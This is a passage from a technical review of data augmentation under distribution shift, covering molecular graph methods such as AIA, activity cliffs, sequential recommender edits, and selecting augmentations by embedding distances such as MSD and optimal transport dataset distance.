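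On most datasets, performance rose and then fell as substitution was repeated more times, and three repetitions usually worked better than one or five.

These experiments show that using chemical knowledge produces better edits, but they do not measure robustness to a shift. Sun and colleagues divided each dataset into training, validation and test molecules without reserving new scaffolds or sizes for testing. They also pretrained on molecules from the same dataset they later tested on, apparently including the test molecules without their labels.

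### Learning what to preserve

*Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Sui, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA), which needs no list of chemical rules. The method assumes that a stable part of each graph determines its label, as a functional group often determines a chemical property. The rest of the graph, usually including the scaffold, is called the environment. AIA tries to change the environment as much as possible without changing the stable part.

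The starting point is a classifier $f$ that does well on the worst distribution in the neighbourhood of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{\tilde P:\,D(\tilde P,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[\ell(f(g),y)\big].$$

Here $g$ is a graph and $y$ its label. The distance $D$ is the least average cost of turning graphs from one distribution into graphs from the other, where the cost of an edit is the squared distance between the embeddings before and after it. A suitable radius $\rho$ is hard to choose, so Sui and colleagues drop the limit and penalise the cost instead. They train an editing network $T_1$ to solve

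$$\max_{T_1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(T_1(g)),y)-\gamma\,\|h(T_1(g))-h(g)\|^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the encoder. The editor looks for changes that make the classifier fail, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily it pays for straying from the original.

On its own, the editor would soon remove the functional group, since that makes the classifier fail most reliably. A second network, $T_2$, therefore marks the stable part. Both networks produce masks, which assign every atom and bond a number between 0 and 1. The program combines the editor's mask $M_{\text{adv}}$ with the protective mask $M_{\text{sta}}$:

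$$\tilde M=(1-M_{\text{sta}})\,M_{\text{adv}}+M_{\text{sta}}.$$

It then multiplies each atom's features and each bond's strength by the combined value. Suppose the editor assigns two atoms a value of 0.2, which would nearly erase them. If the protective mask assigns the first atom 0.9, its combined value is $0.1\times0.2+0.9=0.92$, so its features barely change. If the mask assigns the second atom only 0.1, its combined value is $0.9\times0.2+0.1=0.28$.

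The classifier and the protective network train together on

$$\min_{f,T_2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(T_2(g)),y)+\ell(f(\tilde g),y)\big],$$

where $\tilde g$ is the graph after the combined mask. The first term requires that the stable part alone be enough to predict the label, and the second that the prediction survive a change of environment. Another penalty keeps the stable part close to a chosen share of the graph, because otherwise the network could protect everything. The best share varies: between 30% and 80% worked well for predicting whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, and between 10% and 30% for predicting activity against HIV.

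The protective network learns which atoms matter only from the training labels. If most of the active training molecules happen to share a scaffold, the scaffold also predicts the label, and the network may protect it. AIA sorts robust from spurious features automatically, but it uses no outside knowledge that could correct for a misleading training set.

### Results on new scaffolds and sizes

Zeng and Gan (2025), in *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, extend AIA with contrastive learning. Their version pulls the embedding of the augmented graph towards that of the stable part and pushes the stable part away from the environment. It takes about 5% to 15% longer to train than AIA on molecules. The table gives the AUC in per cent on molecules with new scaffolds or sizes, including the different results that the two papers report for AIA:

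| Test | Plain training | AIA, Sui and colleagues | AIA, Zeng and Gan | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood–brain barrier, new scaffolds | 68.1 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| Blood–brain barrier, new sizes | 78.3 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| HIV, new sizes | 59.9 | 61.6 | 56.3 | 60.4 |

In the original paper, AIA improves on plain training by 1.6 to 2.7 points. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, since AIA's standard deviations range from 1.5 to 5.2 points. But Sui and colleagues found AIA ahead of plain training in every test they ran, including three on artificial graphs, and this consistency is better evidence than any single gain.

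The contrastive version beats AIA in three of the four tests using either paper's lower figures for AIA, but in only one using the original figures. Reported results for other baselines also differ. For training with randomly deleted bonds on HIV data with new scaffolds, Sui and colleagues report 70.8%, while Zeng and Gan report 56.3%. Both papers give identical figures for plain training, so Zeng and Gan seem to have copied some results and produced others themselves. Improvements of one or two points are hard to trust when a baseline differs by 14 points between papers.

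Zeng and Gan also compared methods on six datasets, each split once by scaffold and once by size. The contrastive version beat plain training in eleven of the twelve tests and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.2 points. GREA, an earlier method that also separates a stable part from an environment, gained 2.0 points on average and beat the contrastive version in five tests. Preserving a stable part therefore looks useful, but the contrastive version adds little to what GREA already achieved.

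### Which way the sizes shift

An augmentation that adds atoms would move the data in the wrong direction if the target molecules are smaller than the training molecules. The average numbers of atoms in Zeng and Gan's data show that the direction varies between tests, even within one dataset:

| Test | Atoms in training | Atoms in testing |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, size associated with the label in training | 31.2 | 19.4 |
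| HIV, new sizes | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Blood–brain barrier, new sizes | 27.0 | 12.3 |
| Blood–brain barrier, new scaffolds | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21), new scaffolds | 16.5 | 26.6 |

A program would have to remove more than a third of each molecule's atoms to imitate the first test, and more than half to imitate the second. These edits change a molecule far more than swapping a fragment does, and few labels could be trusted afterward. For the toxicity data, it would have to add atoms instead.

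AIA can't make molecular graphs larger, because its masks only weaken existing atoms and bonds. In one artificial dataset, the training graphs have 17 nodes on average and the test graphs have 87. Sui and colleagues measured the distance between the augmented and test data on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that AIA reduced it from 0.52 to 0.10. Yet accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 55.9%. The measured distance can apparently shrink a lot even when the graph sizes still don't match. On the blood–brain barrier data with new scaffolds, AIA barely reduced the distance, from 0.42 to 0.39, while randomly deleting bonds increased it to 0.74.

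Augmentations don't always need to move molecule sizes in the right direction either. In the first HIV test, size misleadingly predicts the label in the training data, and plain training scores 52.2%, little better than guessing. AIA scores 70.4%, but a method that perturbs the atoms' features and removes nothing scores 73.2%. Discouraging the network from relying on size seems to have mattered more there than producing molecules of the right size.

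Augmentations can match the direction of an expected shift more easily when graphs can grow without losing their meaning. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) merges training graphs into larger ones to prepare the model for larger test graphs. This helped most when the original model did badly, had little effect when it already did well, and could hurt when overdone. The study's real datasets record social connections. It would be less obvious how to label two merged molecules.

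Size and scaffold may also be useful features. Large molecules generally cross the blood–brain barrier less easily than small ones, so a model that predicts crossing should not ignore size. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) tested models on molecules with new scaffolds in four laboratory assays. A method that modelled the differences between scaffold groups did better on all four than methods designed to ignore them. This counts against treating the scaffold as background, as AIA's designers usually do.

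### Activity cliffs

An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with very similar structures but very different effects. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) note in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* that replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target protein by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand. The edit may break a crucial hydrogen bond or make the molecule collide with part of the protein.

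Cliffs are common in drug data. In *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023) report how many molecules belong to cliffs in MoleculeACE, a benchmark built to study them: 25% in the dataset for one hormone receptor, 36% for a cannabinoid receptor and 48% for a blood-clotting protein. They issued the correction because a software error had mislabelled some cliff pairs and affected the split between training and test data, but their conclusions stayed the same.

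Contrastive pretraining on slightly edited molecules can make a network worse at recognising cliffs, which are pairs of similar molecules with different effects, because it rewards similar embeddings for similar structures. Graph networks already have this weakness. Kim and Kang (2025) found in *GraphCliff* that ordinary graph networks gave such pairs almost indistinguishable embeddings. Simpler models that use fingerprints, which list the small substructures in a molecule, have done better on cliffs.

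One of MoCL's extensions also trains the model to represent different molecules similarly if their fingerprints are alike. It defines similarity as $N_{12}/(N_1+N_2-N_{12})$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the substructures in each molecule and $N_{12}$ counts those they share. For example, two molecules with 40 and 42 substructures, of which they share 38, have a similarity of $38/44\approx0.86$. The extension raised the average AUC on the seven datasets from 76.3% to 78.8%, so structural similarity is a helpful guide on average. But on an activity cliff, the extension gives similar representations to two molecules that the model needs to tell apart.

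Surendran and Miranda-Quintana tried the opposite approach on the 30 MoleculeACE datasets. Their training losses pulled together the embeddings of molecules with similar measured activity and pushed apart those of molecules with different activity. The embeddings reflected activity much better, but only some of the losses improved predictions on cliff molecules, and only slightly. The effect varied greatly between datasets, and no loss was best on all of them.

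### Checking the labels of edited molecules

Before edited molecules are used for supervised training, someone has to check that their old labels still apply. The easiest check is whether the edited graph is a possible molecule, which software such as RDKit can test. *MolHIT* (2026) uses RDKit to check new molecules that a generative model builds around a fixed scaffold. This check only rules out chemically invalid molecules, and a valid one can still have lost its activity.

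Existing measurements of matched pairs, molecules that are identical except for one small modification, provide a better test. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) analysed 25 million such pairs for 50 targets. A builder could look up the pairs that differ by a given substitution and count how often the label changed. If it stayed the same in all of 30 independent pairs, the builder could be 95% confident that the substitution changes the label less than about 10% of the time. This result would apply only to that target and to molecules like those in the pairs, since a substitution that preserves the label for one protein may change it for another.

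When no measurements exist, a second model can estimate which labels to trust. Wu (2026), in *A Semi-supervised Molecular Learning Framework for Activity Cliff Estimation*, gives unlabelled molecules provisional labels and uses a separate "instructor" model to rate how reliable each label is. This improved graph networks' predictions on 30 cliff datasets. The same instructor could in principle screen edited molecules, but Cuccarese's results suggest it could be unreliable, especially for the new scaffolds that a shift brings. Predictions there of which modification to make had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with measured outcomes, and this fell to −0.31 for new scaffolds.

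Models can predict better than chance where in a molecule an edit is risky. Cuccarese's model ranked first the position most prone to activity cliffs, where a small edit sharply changes the molecule's activity, 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. A builder could forbid edits at the positions the model ranks highest, then have a laboratory measure a sample of the remaining edits.

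That sample should include plenty of active molecules, because errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 edited copies are labelled "active" and the other 9,500 "inactive". If the edits destroy activity in 20% of the first group and create it in 1% of the second, the program has mislabelled 195 copies, just under 2% of the total. But 100 of these errors are among the 500 copies labelled "active". A random sample of 100 copies would contain only about five labelled "active", so it would probably miss the problem.

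### Editing the history of a user

A sequential recommender receives a list of the items someone has bought, watched or clicked on, $[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_n]$, and predicts the next item, which is the label. The company running it can foresee several changes. Some products will become more popular and others less, people will choose different items in December than in June, and a redesigned app may make sessions shorter. A new recommender will also show people different items, which will affect what they choose.

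The usual edits to histories did not originate as imitations of these changes. *Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2020) took cropping from computer vision and masking from language models, and proposed reordering on the assumption that the exact order often doesn't matter. But each edit resembles some changes more than others:

| Edit | Change that it can imitate |
|---|---|
| Keep only a stretch of the history (cropping) | Shorter sessions, or newer users |
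| Shuffle a stretch of the history (reordering) | People meeting the same items in another order |
| Hide or delete items (masking) | Gaps in the records |
| Replace items with similar ones (substitution) | Products being discontinued and replaced |
| Add similar items (insertion) | Longer sessions |
| Give some examples more weight (reweighting) | Changes in popularity, including seasonal ones |
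| Estimate choices under other recommendations (counterfactual generation) | A new recommender |

*Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Multiple Augmentation for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) points out that all edits to a sequence rely on the assumption that the result still reflects the user's preferences. Suppose a shopper buys a phone, a charger, and then a case. If the charger is swapped for another brand, the case is still a sensible next purchase. But if the phone is swapped for another model, the case is the wrong size, and if the phone is cropped out, the reason for buying a case is gone.

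*Data Augmentation as Free Lunch* (2025) compares how much such edits change a history. Substitution and masking changed histories less than cropping did and worked better. Reordering and insertion disrupted the sequence of choices. Even the better edits did harm when they altered key interactions, like the phone in this example, so the paper uses language models to identify those interactions.

That ranking applies to predictions about the same users under similar conditions. If sessions are about to become much shorter, a cropped history may resemble the new sessions more closely because it differs more from the original. *Self-Supervised Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that cropping and masking leave even less information in histories that are already short, so substitution and insertion suit them better.

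Some edits can vary a session's length without inventing a label. Tan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Improved Recurrent Neural Networks for Session-based Recommendations*, turn every beginning of a session into a training example. A session of items $a,b,c,d$ yields three: $a$ followed by $b$; $a,b$ followed by $c$; and $a,b,c$ followed by $d$. Each label is an item that the person chose next. They combined this with a method for handling changes in the data over time. On one public dataset, they report a 12.8% relative improvement in how often the right item was among the top 20 suggestions. That figure covers both techniques together, so we can't tell from it how much the extra examples contributed.

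*ELBO_TDS* (2025), a system for large commercial recommenders, uses augmentations designed for change over time. Its designers first examined how different features fluctuate. The system then varies numerical features, such as averages, within a controlled range and alters the length and content of user histories. It changes only a random subset of features in each example so that the copies remain realistic.

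### Popularity, seasons and the recommender's own influence

Because the label is an item, a change in popularity is a label shift, which calls for weights rather than edits. If $p_S(y)$ is an item's share of choices in the training data and $p_T(y)$ its expected share in use, each example with that item as its label gets the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

Suppose gloves make up 1% of purchases in the training data, and the shop expects 4% in winter. Each glove purchase then gets a weight of 4, and every other purchase gets a weight of $0.96/0.99\approx0.97$ if the other products keep their relative shares. This works only for products that people have already bought, and it assumes that glove buyers have similar histories in both seasons. If winter histories also contain more coats and boots, giving extra weight to last winter's examples would capture both changes.

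Making a training example from every prefix of a session also changes the mix of labels, because items from the middle of sessions become labels too. *Pay Attention to Sequence Split* (2026) finds that splitting sequences this way can distort comparisons between recommenders, because researchers often overlook it. The paper concludes that augmentation helps when it reshapes the training data's distribution, and that merely adding examples or perturbing them at random is not enough.

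The recommender's influence on user histories is harder to imitate. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, give the example of a system that never recommends a certain genre of film to a group of users. These users' records contain no films of that genre, which is little evidence of whether they would like one. Deleting and shuffling items cannot supply the missing information.

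Counterfactual generation tries to estimate what would have happened under different conditions. Zhao and colleagues describe one method that does this for links in a graph, such as those between users and films. For a given pair, it finds a similar pair that was in the other condition and uses that pair's outcome as the new label. A shop could find a customer with nearly the same history who was shown different products, and use that customer's choice as the label. The label's accuracy depends on the match, since two customers with the same purchases may have received different recommendations for a reason that also affects their taste. A small trial that shows randomly chosen products to some users would reveal how accurate these labels are.

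### Testing on later data

Testing whether a recommender is prepared for future changes requires data from after the training period. Many studies instead use a leave-one-out test, which hides each user's last item and trains on everything else. If one user's last purchase was in March and other users' training data extend to December, the model can learn what became popular after March. *Time to Split* (2025) finds that leave-one-out results agree less well with realistic evaluations and that using this test can change which recommender appears best. It recommends splitting the data at one cutoff date for all users.

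*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reports such a test. The latest 10% of all users' interactions are used for testing, and the latest 10% of the rest for validation. Out of a million interactions, this leaves about 810,000 available for training, with 90,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each recommender predicts every test interaction from those before it. The score is the share of predictions in which the right item is among the top ten suggestions, calculated for each user and then averaged across users.

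A simple graph-based rule called TGH scored highest on five of the six datasets. Trained recommenders won only on the sixth, a set of film ratings. Using later data does not by itself make a benchmark difficult, and an augmentation that raises a trained model's score on one of these five datasets may still leave the model behind TGH.

The experiment compares recommenders but does not test whether imitating a future change helps. Such a test would train the same model twice on data from before the cutoff, once with edits that match the expected change and once with generic edits of equal strength, then compare the two versions on later data. Without this comparison, the results for cropping, substitution and masking do not show whether a builder who correctly predicts shorter sessions would benefit from editing the training data to match.

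For molecules, splits by scaffold or size are stricter tests than random splits, but they don't replace testing on later data. Cuccarese's model of cliff-prone positions scored 0.910 on a measure of ranking quality where random guessing scores 0.839. It did as well on new scaffolds (0.913), but on molecules from a later period it scored 0.878, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing.

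## Choosing among augmentations by comparing embeddings with a target sample

Domain knowledge often narrows the choice of augmentation but doesn't settle it. A team installing a camera in a darker forest might consider lowering the brightness of its training photographs, adding motion blur, imitating infrared, or combining these, each at several strengths. If the team has a few photographs from the new site, it can embed them alongside the augmented training photographs and see which augmentation brings the two sets of embeddings closest.

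A classic result on domain adaptation gives some reason to expect this to work. *ActiveAugment* (2026) summarises it as saying that a model's error on the target is at most its error on the source plus the divergence between their feature distributions. The full bound also adds the smallest combined error that any one model can reach on both source and target. This term is large if, say, the transformed coyotes look like the target's foxes, which is impossible to detect from unlabelled embeddings.

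### The procedure

1. Choose a trained encoder $\phi$ and keep it fixed.
2. Embed the target sample.
3. Apply each candidate to the same set of training images and embed the copies. Treat the unaltered images as one of the candidates.
4. Measure the distance between each candidate's copies and the target sample.
5. Rank the candidates, then repeat the ranking on random subsets of the target sample to see whether the order holds.
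6. Look at copies from the best candidates and drop any candidate that changes labels.
7. Train a model with each of the two or three that remain, and compare their accuracy on labelled target examples or on a held-out training domain.

Retraining the encoder with each candidate would change the scale of the distances, so distances for different candidates would no longer be comparable. The label check is necessary because an augmentation can bring an image's embedding closer to the target while removing the image's content. For example, if the target photographs come from a dark forest, an almost black copy of a coyote photograph may have an embedding close to theirs.

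*Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) automates part of this check. Its program makes random crops, flips and colour changes of an image, then keeps the copies whose embeddings are most similar to the class's text embedding. On satellite images and photographs of skin lesions, it tended to discard copies in which the relevant region was missing or darkened. However, it always discards the same number of copies, such as 5 out of 20, which is sometimes too few, according to the paper.

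Researchers have long used distance to the target as a selection criterion. *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014) tested where to attach an extra layer to a network transferring from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures. The mean distance between source and target features correctly identified the best and worst places. The same reasoning applies to augmentations, although the experiment compared only parts of a network.

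### Three distances

The mean-embedding distance compares only the averages. For $N$ augmented training images $x'_i$ and $n$ target images $t_j$, it is

$$d_{\text{mean}}=\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x'_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(t_j)\right\|.$$

This is a simple form of maximum mean discrepancy. *Learning unbiased features* (2014) gives the squared version and notes that, with a rich enough set of features in place of $\phi$ and enough data, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With an ordinary embedding, two very different sets of images can have the same average.

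Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed the minimal sample distance (MSD). It concerns corruptions, which are low-level changes to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that leave its content recognisable. They describe a transformation $t$ by its average effect on the embeddings of a fixed set of images $S$:

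$$f(t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\big[\phi(t(x))-\phi(x)\big].$$

An augmentation scheme $p_a$ produces many individual transformations, such as "rotate by 12 degrees, then brighten by a fifth". The MSD is the distance from the average effect of a corruption $p_c$ to the nearest of the transformations in a sample $\mathcal A$ drawn from the scheme:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

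Because it is a minimum, it can only fall as the sample grows, so every scheme must get the same number of draws.

The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) also takes labels into account. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, define it as the least cost of moving one labelled dataset onto another. Moving an example $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ costs

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\sqrt{\|x-x'\|^2+W_2^2(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})},$$

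where $\alpha_y$ is the distribution of the inputs with label $y$. The inputs can be embeddings or raw pixels. The distance between the datasets is then

$$d_{\text{OT}}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d\big((x_i,y_i),(x'_j,y'_j)\big).$$

The weight $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from source example $i$ to target example $j$. Every source example sends out the same total, and every target example receives the same total.

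The label term $W_2$ is itself a transport distance. To make it fast to compute, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi treat each class as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which gives

$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2})^{1/2}\big).$$

With one coordinate, this is just $(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2$.

The OTDD needs a labelled target sample but does not use the class names. It can therefore compare datasets with no classes in common and detect that two datasets group the same inputs differently. However, it cannot detect that an augmentation has swapped two classes. If an augmentation moves the coyotes exactly to where the target's foxes are, and the foxes to where its coyotes are, the OTDD is zero because it matches coyotes with foxes, although a classifier trained on these copies would get every target image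 wrong. If source and target have the same classes, the builder can avoid this problem by calculating the mean-embedding distance within each class and averaging the results.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the average target embedding is $(2,1)$. The table compares three candidate augmentations. Each point is the average embedding of the training images under one setting of an augmentation, and the minimum distance is the distance from the target average to that augmentation's nearest point.

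| Candidate | Where its copies land | Mean distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always at $(2,0)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | half at $(2,1)$, half at $(0,4)$ | 1.8 | 0 |
| C | half at $(2,-4)$, half at $(2,6)$ | 0 | 5.0 |

B's copies average $(1,2.5)$, so B's mean distance is $\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}\approx1.8$. A is therefore better than B by the mean distance but worse by the minimum distance. C's mean distance is zero even though none of its copies is within 5 units of the target average, so the mean distance can be a very poor measure of fit.

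Optimal transport reveals the problem with C. If all the target embeddings were exactly at $(2,1)$, C's copies would have to move an average distance of 5.0 to reach them. The average would be 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B, because half of B's copies are $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$ away. Transport thus agrees with the mean distance about A and B. Both penalize B for the copies that land elsewhere, whereas the minimum distance ignores them.

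### How many target examples a ranking needs

So far the target average was known exactly. Suppose instead that the team estimates it from $n$ independent photographs, and that target embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate. Let $\hat m$ be the estimate, and let $a=(2,0)$ and $b=(1,2.5)$ be the averages for A and B. The difference between the squared mean distances is

$$\|\hat m-b\|^2-\|\hat m-a\|^2=\|b\|^2-\|a\|^2-2(b-a)\cdot\hat m.$$

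Its true value is $3.25-1=2.25$. Only the last term varies from sample to sample, so the standard error is

$$2\,\|b-a\|\,\frac{2}{\sqrt n}=\frac{10.8}{\sqrt n}.$$

With five photographs, the standard error is 4.8, more than twice the gap. If the errors are roughly normal, the team would wrongly rank B ahead of A about 32% of the time with five photographs and about 18% of the time with 20. With about 92 photographs, the standard error falls to half the gap, and the team would get the order wrong only about 2% of the time.

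The minimum distance is hardly more stable. With five photographs, A comes out ahead of B about 29% of the time.

The formula depends only on how much the target varies along the line joining the two candidates' averages, so the hundreds of coordinates in real embeddings do not in themselves make the comparison harder. Estimating the average from few photographs inflates both squared distances by the same amount, here $8/5=1.6$, which cancels in the difference.

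This cancellation does not extend to distances that compare covariances. The best known of these is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image generators that applies the formula for $W_2^2$ above to two whole sets of embeddings. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives cases where the usual FID estimate ranks two distributions in the wrong order most of the time, even with equal sample sizes, and proves that no unbiased estimator exists. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so comparing generators at a fixed sample size is unreliable.

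*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, the usual estimator needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, even when one of the two distributions is known. For an embedding of 512 numbers, $d^2$ is about 262,000. One of the paper's improved estimators works with 10,000 images in practice, but a builder who has only a handful of target examples is better off comparing just the averages of the embeddings, not their covariances.

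All these numbers apply only if the photographs are independent, but camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal within seconds. Twenty photographs from four such bursts give little more information than four independent photographs, so a team should spread its sample over different days and animals.

### Tests on corrupted images

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on whether a network needs most of its training images to resemble the target or only some of them. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training networks on a mix of images, some with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and the rest with motion blur, and testing them on images with impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images falls, the mean distance to the test corruption rises linearly, so with 10% noise it is at 90% of its value for pure blur. But the test error and the MSD both stayed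 low until the share was almost zero. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples.

The result supports B in the two-dimensional case, since half of B's copies match the target average and none of A's do. It is not conclusive, because a network may also generalise from $(2,0)$ to images one unit away.

A larger experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour, and used each of the $2^9=512$ subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained a classifier with each scheme and compared its error on each corruption with the MSD, which they calculated using 100 images, 100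 draws of the corruption and 100,000 draws of the augmentation.

Schemes with a smaller MSD tended to have a lower error. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The mean distance mostly correlated poorly with the error, as the mixing experiment would suggest. This is because a broad scheme comes close to many corruptions while its average lies far from each of them.

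The MSD worked even when the scheme did not include the corruption. None of the nine transformations is a blur, but superimposing shifted copies of a photograph produces a similar effect. In a smaller experiment, training with geometric transformations clearly reduced the error on motion blur, but training with colour changes did not.

The correlation was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the encoder may represent brightness badly because it is a single statistic that varies widely between ordinary images. This is a problem for anyone with a new camera, since brightness is among the things most likely to change.

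They also tested training on only the most similar transformations. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, a published scheme that combines many edits, and sorted them by distance to the 15 corruptions. Compared with training on all of AugMix, training on only the closest 100 or so lowered the error by roughly one point, while training on only the most distant ones raised it by about five. Removing dissimilar transformations from a broad scheme therefore helps only a little, but error rises considerably if the scheme contains nothing similar to the target.

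### What the corruption tests had that a new camera lacks

Mintun and colleagues calculate $f(c)$ by applying the corruption $c$ to clean images, so the content of each image appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels. A photograph from a new camera has no clean counterpart. The team can instead subtract the average training embedding from the average target embedding, as the two-dimensional case does implicitly, but the result will include any differences in what the two sets of photographs show as well as the effect of the camera.

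Mintun and colleagues note that someone who knows the corruption can train on it, so if the team could apply the new camera's effect to any image, it would not need to choose an augmentation. They designed the MSD to explain why augmentations succeed on a benchmark, and they used the same embedding to find new corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. They did not test using the MSD to choose an augmentation based on a few target photographs.

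Pairs would make the estimate of the gap much more precise. Suppose most of the standard deviation of 2 in the earlier case comes from content, and the camera's effect on a photograph varies by only 0.3 in each coordinate. With five pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.7, compared with 4.8 for five unpaired photographs. Some builders can produce pairs. For example, a field team can mount the new camera beside an old one for a few days, and a hospital can scan the same slides on both of its scanners.

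### Tests of optimal transport

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used their distance, OTDD, to compare augmentations for a real target. In one test, the source was MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and the target was USPS (7,291 digits from the US postal service). They made several versions of MNIST by rotating or cropping the digits. For each version, they measured the distance to USPS, trained a small network on that version and then fine-tuned the network on USPS. Cropping reduced the distance and improved the final result, while most rotations did the opposite. This makes sense because USPS digits fill more of the frame than MNIST digits, and both sets are upright.

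In a second test, they varied the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and transferred to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Both tests showed a strong, statistically significant correlation between distance and transfer. However, they left out pairs whose accuracy varied too much between runs from the second test, which may have made its correlation look stronger.

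These tests differ slightly from the situation of a builder with a handful of target examples, because Alvarez-Melis and Fusi scored each network after fine-tuning it on labelled target data, which can repair some of the damage from a poor augmentation. They do not say how many examples they used to calculate the distances for the augmentations. In a separate check on subsets of MNIST and USPS, they found that the OTDD settles towards a fixed value as the samples grow and that small USPS samples give more variable distances.

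Exact transport becomes slow with large datasets, because the time it takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, propose a faster version. It reduces each labelled example to a single number,

$$z=\psi_0\,\theta^\top x+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\psi_k\left[\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{x'\in y}\frac{(\theta^\top x')^{\lambda_k}}{\lambda_k!}\right],$$

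where $\theta$ is a random direction, the $\psi_k$ are random weights and the $\lambda_k$ are random whole numbers. The bracket summarises the $n_y$ examples that share the label $y$. (For photographs, they replace $\theta^\top x$ with random convolutions.) Optimal transport between two lists of numbers is easy, since sorting both lists and matching them in order gives the cheapest solution. The program repeats this with many random projections and averages the costs.

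They repeated the Tiny-ImageNet experiment with this distance. Its rank correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10 was $-0.74$, compared with $-0.70$ for exact OTDD. The correlation should be negative, since smaller distances should go with higher accuracy. The sliced version used 50,000 examples from each dataset and took almost 15 hours, while the exact version used 5,000 and took more than 20. When they compared whole handwriting datasets instead of augmentations, both distances had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the loss in accuracy from transfer. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had found a strong correlation in a similar comparison, though they scored transfer differently.

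Exact transport is fast to compute with a target sample of 20 photographs, but the distance it gives is biased. Suppose the 512 coordinates of an embedding vary independently with variance 1, and the sample contains five photographs. A perfect augmentation produces copies with exactly the target distribution, but transport must match each copy to one of the five photographs, at an average squared distance of about 970. A useless augmentation that turns every image into the same average grey picture, with its embedding at the centre of the distribution, has an average squared distance of 512. With unlimited target data the perfect augmentation would have a distance of zero, so the small sample reverses the ranking. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which weakens the effect, but a builder should be suspicious of a candidate that wins by making all its copies alike.

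### If the class mix differs or the encoder misses the shift

A target sample whose mix of classes differs from the source's can distort the ranking, no matter how large the sample is. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding puts the source coyotes at 0 and the source foxes at 10, and the new camera shifts both by $+2$. The source has equal numbers of each, but four fifths of the target photographs show coyotes, so the target average is $0.8\times2+0.2\times12=4$. The correct augmentation shifts the source average from 5 to 7, which is 3 away from the target average. Doing nothing leaves it only 1 away, and a shift of $-1$, which is in the wrong direction, matches the target average exactly.

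With a few labels, the team can compare coyotes with coyotes and foxes with foxes, and the correct augmentation then has a distance of zero. Without labels, it can weight the source photographs to match the proportions it expects at the new site. The most common class may be "empty", because moving grass also triggers the cameras, and empty photographs show the scenery but not how the animals will look.

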